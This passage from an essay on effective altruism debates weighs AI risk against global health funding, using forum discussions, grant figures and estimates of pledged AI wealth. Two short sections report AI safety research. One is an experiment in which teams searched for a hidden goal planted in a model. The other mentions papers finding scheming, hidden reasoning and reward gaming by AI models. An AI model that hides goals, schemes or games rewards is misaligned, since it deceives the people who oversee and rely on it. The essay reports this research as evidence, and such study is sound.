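Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours thought the risks from AI were high enough to justify putting AI first without fanaticism, though doing so might require caring somewhat about future people. zdgroff called this view reasonable and disagreed only mildly.

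If the programme also protects 72 billion future people who would otherwise never live, it breaks even at 0.00025 percentage points, a tenth of the earlier figure. With trillions of future people, almost any belief that the programme helps will make it look better than any clinic. Measured results from global health then hardly affect the comparison, which is what worries people about fanaticism.

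AI risk could also reduce the value of global health work, since a child saved from malaria gains less if everyone dies a few years later. This effect is fairly small unless the risk is very high. A 10% chance that everyone dies soon would raise the cost of saving a full life from $5,000 to at most about $5,600, and doubling the cost would take a 50% chance.

### Has AI safety work helped?

In March 2025, Laing relayed other people's doubts about AI safety work, including effective altruism's "sketchy record to date". He had expressed his own doubt about that record in September 2023, in the discussion of *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic*. People worried about AI safety had founded Anthropic, and Laing said the deal would push him further towards thinking that its creation had been bad for the world. He expected Amazon to keep pressing for more and to care less and less about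 safety.

Another commenter replied that Amazon would otherwise have put its billions into a company that didn't care about safety, so Anthropic was in effect taxing the industry to pay for safety research. Someone else doubted that such a company would have been competitive, because Anthropic's founders had been responsible for much of OpenAI's early success. Laing admitted that he wasn't an AI expert and had offered a "hot take" without looking deeply into the deal. The disagreement is about what would have happened without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

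In other comments up to April 2024, Laing praised MIRI's humility in putting policy and communication ahead of the technical research it had done for years. He also replied to someone in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) who was unsure whether the field was doing more harm than good. Laing, who described himself as an outsider to the field, found this chilling and hoped the situation was less bleak than it sounded.

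Dylan Matthews was a much firmer sceptic. After going to an effective altruism conference in 2015 as a journalist, he wrote in Vox that speculation about AI might distract the movement from helping poor people and animals. In 2026 he wrote that he had obviously been wrong. He had assumed that mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would already be reacting if AI were going to matter so much, and he had been biased against anything that sounded like futurism. He now has much more trust in the people who took AI seriously. He pointed to two forecasters from this community whose predictions for 2025 were very accurate, except that they expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety, so he isn't neutral, but his account of what he got wrong is convincing.

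His retraction mostly weakens doubts about how soon powerful AI will arrive. One reader, who had also dismissed AI, accepted that the safety community had been right about AI's progress but saw no clear evidence that the community's work had reduced the danger. He argued that AI companies would probably have done much of the research anyway, because they want reliable products that they can understand, though he admitted knowing little about the field. Others listed achievements, including government safety institutes, independent evaluators and training programmes. Another commenter noted that these are steps towards reducing risk, while the sceptic was asking whether the steps worked. Someone replied that AI hadn't yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

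One experiment provided more direct evidence. Researchers gave an AI model a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while a fourth that could only exchange messages with it failed. The sceptic thought the test was artificial, like killing cancer cells in a dish. That is fair, but laboratory results are a normal early step in medicine too, and this experiment showed that the methods could find a hidden goal. It didn't show whether companies would have developed those methods without the safety movement.

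A more serious criticism is that people who saw AI coming helped speed it up. henryaj describes in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* how Amodei, while at OpenAI, pushed to use all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer to train one language model, although some colleagues wanted to go more gradually. He later left to found Anthropic, which built its own leading models. Anyone who blames the safety movement for this should also credit it with the research and warnings that came from the same people. Weighing the harm against the benefit would require another estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

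Researchers can observe some of the behaviour that worries people. In the March 2025 discussion of the announcement by 80,000 Hours and Bowerman, Chana Messinger pointed to papers that had found at least some scheming, hidden reasoning and gaming of rewards by AI models. Such findings are evidence that the problem is real, but they don't show how likely a catastrophe is or how much another billion dollars of safety work would reduce the risk.

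## Is global health short of money and attention within effective altruism?

Global health still gets more of the movement's money than any other cause, and its total grew in 2025, although spending on catastrophic risks grew faster. Attention is harder to measure, but several people who work outside AI, including Laing, think it has moved away from them.

### Attention

On 27 March 2025, a week after the argument over 80,000 Hours, Laing wrote that the EA Forum was "becoming a little thin on the ground for us Global Health Folks". He asked people to share any thoughts on the subject, deep or shallow, and promised to try to reply. Toby Tremlett offered to help health bloggers republish their work on the forum. Lorenzo Buonanno pointed out that GiveWell published plenty of interesting material on its own site but had reposted only its job adverts to the forum in the past year. Some of the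 shortage was therefore easy to fix, and Sarah Cheng soon asked GiveWell for its writing on the American aid cuts.

Nobody in the thread counted posts by cause, but Laing had noticed AI's prominence well before 80,000 Hours changed course. In September 2023, during a themed week about jobs, he remarked that, for the first time in his experience, the front page had no AI content.

The funder Open Philanthropy saw the same trend. In a 2025 update on its grants to projects that help people give or find careers, it wrote that effective altruism's growing focus on global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, was making things harder for health and wellbeing projects.

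In 2026 a forum member who doesn't work on AI complained that the movement's conferences had become less useful, because most attendees could rarely help with work outside AI. Someone replied that the careers organisation Probably Good had listed 148 jobs in four days, only ten of them labelled as AI safety. Both could be right, since a health researcher can have plenty of jobs to apply for and still meet few colleagues at a conference.

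### Money

The broadest tally comes from Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. Its *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) estimated that the movement directed about $2 billion to effective charities in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024.

| Cause | All money in 2025 | Coefficient Giving | Everyone except Coefficient Giving and GiveWell |
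|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 50% | 35% | 40% |
| Global catastrophic risks | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Climate change | 5% | not listed | 20% |
| Other or unknown | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Catastrophic risks received about 20% of the money in 2024, so their share rose by half in a year. Moore gives no overall share for global health in 2024, but funding for it almost certainly increased, because all the money that didn't go to catastrophic risks that year came to $960 million, slightly less than the roughly $1 billion health received in 2025. Excluding Coefficient Giving, health funding roughly doubled, from about $330 million to $690 million.

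Whether health's share fell depends on Coefficient Giving's 2024 grants. If more than about two fifths of them went to health, the overall share was above 50% that year and has since fallen. The funder's grants for technical AI safety did rise, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, Alexander Berger reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That is still well below the more than $400 million for people and farm animals reported in Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026).

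*Historical EA funding data* (2025), an earlier post by a forum user called Jacco, initially reported that AI and other longtermist work was crowding out global health. Jacco withdrew some of the conclusions after readers supplied missing figures. The corrected data showed that GiveWell's funding held steady while the movement's total funding grew. One reader also found that health grants fell by 9% between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13% for longtermist causes and 23% for animal welfare.

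Health funding has risen sharply in 2026. Coefficient Giving raised its contribution for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025, had passed $400 million by July 2026, and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion for the year. The two $1 billion figures overlap because GiveWell's total includes grants that Coefficient Giving pays for.

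Coefficient Giving describes the increase as a "one-off surge". It expects more donors to arrive later, so it wants to fill the cheapest gaps now and help charities grow in time to use the new money. Expectations about AI also play a part. If advanced AI arrives safely and makes the world much richer, there will be less need for health aid in future, so someone who expects AGI soon can have a good reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner. One forum commenter thought the increase was a mistake, because money for AI, biosecurity and some other causes would do more good over ten years.

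Global health still has less money than it could use. More than four million children under five die each year in low- and middle-income countries, and GiveWell expects funding needs to stay far above what it can raise.

### How much money makes a cause a priority?

In July 2024, the forum was debating whether the welfare of AI systems should be a priority for effective altruism. The organisers had defined a priority as something that gets at least 5% of the movement's funding. Laing thought this was too high, because at most 20 causes could qualify, and realistically 5 to 15. He proposed 1%. Jason answered that this would allow up to 100 priorities and make the word less meaningful, and Laing raised his proposal to 2%.

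Two percent of Moore's total for 2025 is about $40 million, and global health got about 25 times that. Laing suspected that nets, deworming and cash transfers should count as separate causes, which would make the threshold harder for each of them to meet, but global health as a whole is far above it. The threshold can't show whether a large cause has enough money. It is more useful for small causes like AI welfare, where it gives people something definite to argue about.

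### Money from outside the movement

In November 2024 Laing argued that people in effective altruism spend a lot of effort deciding which good cause should get the next dollar, when bringing in a dollar from elsewhere might do ten times as much good. He suggested that charities help each other apply to outside funders, and that people choosing which new charities to start should favor ideas that could attract outside money. He was especially interested in climate funds, because many of the climate projects he saw in northern Uganda "might as well be burning money". The charity GiveDirectly had already persuaded some climate funders to pay for cash transfers to poor households.

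Karthik Tadepalli, an economics writer on the forum, replied that the value is simple to calculate:

Value per dollar spent on fundraising = dollars raised × (good done per dollar in the new use − good done per dollar in the old use)

If GiveDirectly spends $1 to raise $10 that would otherwise have achieved nothing, the fundraising is worth ten times as much as giving the dollar away in cash. Tadepalli thought the hard part was getting the money, because hundreds of other organisations also want it. The Centre for Effective Aid Policy, which tried to improve how governments spend aid, had closed after finding that most budgets were already committed and charities competed for the rest. Tadepalli concluded that charities should take such fundraising opportunities when they arise, but can't rely on them alone. Laing largely agreed, but doubted that many people were trying hard to get climate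 money.

Applying to funders outside effective altruism also takes more work. Laing had applied twice to funders close to effective altruism and found it perhaps a tenth of the work of his other applications. A small charity might reasonably prefer the easier money even if winning it adds less good overall.

### Whose money should a charity want?

Laing returned to the idea in April 2025 and tried to estimate the relative value of a dollar from different funders. Taking a dollar from GiveWell as 1, he guessed that a dollar from the Gates Foundation might be worth 3, one from a new individual donor 10, and one from a for-profit investor 20. He reasoned that GiveWell would have spent the money almost as well elsewhere, while an investor probably wouldn't have. He wondered whether a company could therefore be 10 to 100 times less effective than a charity and still do as much good.

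Mo Putera replied that the value of the alternative should be subtracted. He imagined a charity that produces 50,000 units of benefit per $1 million, where one unit is the benefit of doubling one person's consumption for a year. He then used GiveWell's estimates of what other funders' money achieves.

| Who pays the $1 million | Benefit if spent elsewhere | Extra benefit from funding the charity |
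|---|---|---|
| A hypothetical investor | 500 | 49,500 |
| A government, from its malaria, vitamin A and vaccine budget | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| The Global Fund, which finances treatment of major diseases | 15,400 | 34,600 |
| GiveWell, at ten times the value of cash | 33,500 | 16,500 |
| Open Philanthropy, by a rough conversion | 70,000 | −20,000 |

For this charity, government money is worth about 2.7 times as much as GiveWell's. Even money that would otherwise do nothing is worth only three times as much, so Laing's figure of 20 is far too high in this case. A company funded with such money would have to be about a third as effective as the charity to match a GiveWell grant to the charity.

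The ratio can be much larger for a charity that barely beats GiveWell's other options. If such a charity produces 35,000 units, a GiveWell grant adds only 1,500, while a government grant adds 30,000, or 20 times as much. Laing was right that the source of the money can matter enormously, but each funder's multiplier varies by charity.

Putera called his conversion for Open Philanthropy naive, and it was probably too high. Coefficient Giving later equated 1,000 on its own scale with 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. At that rate, the bar Putera used is about 32,000 units, and the grant would have added 18,000 units instead of losing 20,000.

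GiveWell has since lowered its bar to six times its benchmark, or about 20,000 units. A GiveWell grant to Putera's charity would now add about 30,000 units, so government money is worth only 1.5 times as much. As health funders get richer and accept less cost-effective projects, charities have less reason to look for money elsewhere.

### The American aid cuts

Laing disputed the UNAIDS forecast of 6.3 million extra deaths partly because of how he expected governments, patients and drug manufacturers to respond if American money stopped. He expected most African governments to put HIV drugs ahead of other spending, because untreated AIDS would overwhelm their hospitals. He made exceptions for very poor or unstable countries such as South Sudan and Somalia. He also guessed that around half of patients would buy their own medicine if they had to, and that manufacturers would cut their prices.

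He still thought hundreds of thousands of people or more could die, and that treatment for malaria and tuberculosis might suffer as governments moved money to HIV. Jason defended the forecast with a similar point, arguing that a count of deaths misses much of the harm if governments keep HIV treatment going by taking money from illnesses that disable people without killing them. Jason also worried that readers would assume other funders would step in, and so discount a figure that already allowed for this.

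Laing's upper limit of 3.2 million deaths may be too low for the extreme case where nobody gets treatment. He used survival rates from the date of infection, but many patients caught HIV years ago and could become ill sooner without drugs. He also left out babies infected by their untreated mothers, and these babies often die young. Neither point justifies the forecast, because he had good reasons to think many patients would still get treatment.

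The movement's funders have replaced only a small part of the lost aid. GiveWell made 25 grants worth $53 million in 2025 to meet urgent needs caused by the cuts, with about half going to malaria prevention. It spent another $50 million or so in the first half of 2026. Coefficient Giving has launched a $165 million fund to help countries decide which donor-funded health programmes to keep.

In March 2025 Laing recommended an article in *The Economist* arguing that donors should respond to the cuts by dropping programmes that don't work and focusing on things that might, such as health. He was encouraged to see ideas close to effective altruism in a mainstream magazine.

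### Could AI pay for global health?

The AI industry may be the largest new source of health money. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledge at $37.8 billion when the company was still expected to go public, assuming each founder owned about 1.8% of the company.

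That figure implies a company valuation of about $375 billion, and the value of the pledge rises and falls with it. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the same stakes would make the pledge worth about $100 billion, though issuing new shares would shrink those stakes.

The pledge isn't reserved for health. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) lists three unknowns: what the assets will be worth, how much of them donors will give away soon, and how much of that will go to health and wellbeing. If the pledge were worth $100 billion, the founders gave away 5% of it a year, and a fifth of that went to global health, global health would receive $1 billion a year, as much as Coefficient Giving's surge. If each of the three figures were half as large, it would receive $125 million a year.

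There is some reason to expect global health to get a share of the new AI wealth. Moore notes that some of the people becoming rich from AI have given through GiveWell for years, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged as a student to give 10% of his income. But donors who used to pay for malaria nets may now think AI safety is more urgent.

The amounts people quote are at very different stages.

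| Money | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's grants in 2025 | $418 million | Committed to programmes |
| Bed nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, August 2026 | $276 million | Granted |
| Coefficient Giving's 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations | $1 billion | Set aside, partly granted |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $37.8 billion by Transformer's estimate | Promised, for any cause |
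| AI-linked philanthropy | $50–100 billion a year | Possible, for any cause |

The bed-net grant is Coefficient Giving's largest ever, with $212 million of its own money and $64 million from GiveWell. The estimate in the last row comes from *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), a series by the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank. Even the estimate's lower figure is 25 times what the effective altruism movement directed in 2025.

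In August 2026 Laing recommended another *Economist* article, calling it his favourite mainstream piece so far on the "Anthropalypse", a nickname for the expected flood of money. The article reported Berger's argument that the cost of saving one more child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more, and that this would be good news. Donors fund the cheapest ways of saving lives first, and if new money covers all of those, the rest goes to more expensive ones. If a first billion dollars saves 200,000 people at $5,000 per life, a second billion at $15,000 per life achieves less per dollar but still saves about 67,000 more.

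If the cost of saving a life rose from $5,000 to $15,000, a billion-dollar AI safety programme would need to reduce risk only a third as much to match global health. A large increase in global health funding would raise that cost and so strengthen the case for giving the next dollar to something else, unless AI safety also received much more money and used up its own best projects.

Laing would also like AI companies to help his clinics directly. In June 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Corps, a $150 million programme that pays people $85,000 to spend a year helping a charity use AI. Laing was excited, then "gutted" to learn that it would start only in the United States, and he hoped it would expand overseas soon. He thought the effect of such a person on an organisation like OneDay Health would be "mind-blowing", but didn't describe what they would do. At $4,000 per launch, $85,000 would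 open 21 clinics, so the AI helper would need to be very useful to be a better choice than the cash. But Anthropic isn't offering him the cash, and by his own reasoning about outside money, help that would otherwise go to an American charity could be well worth having.
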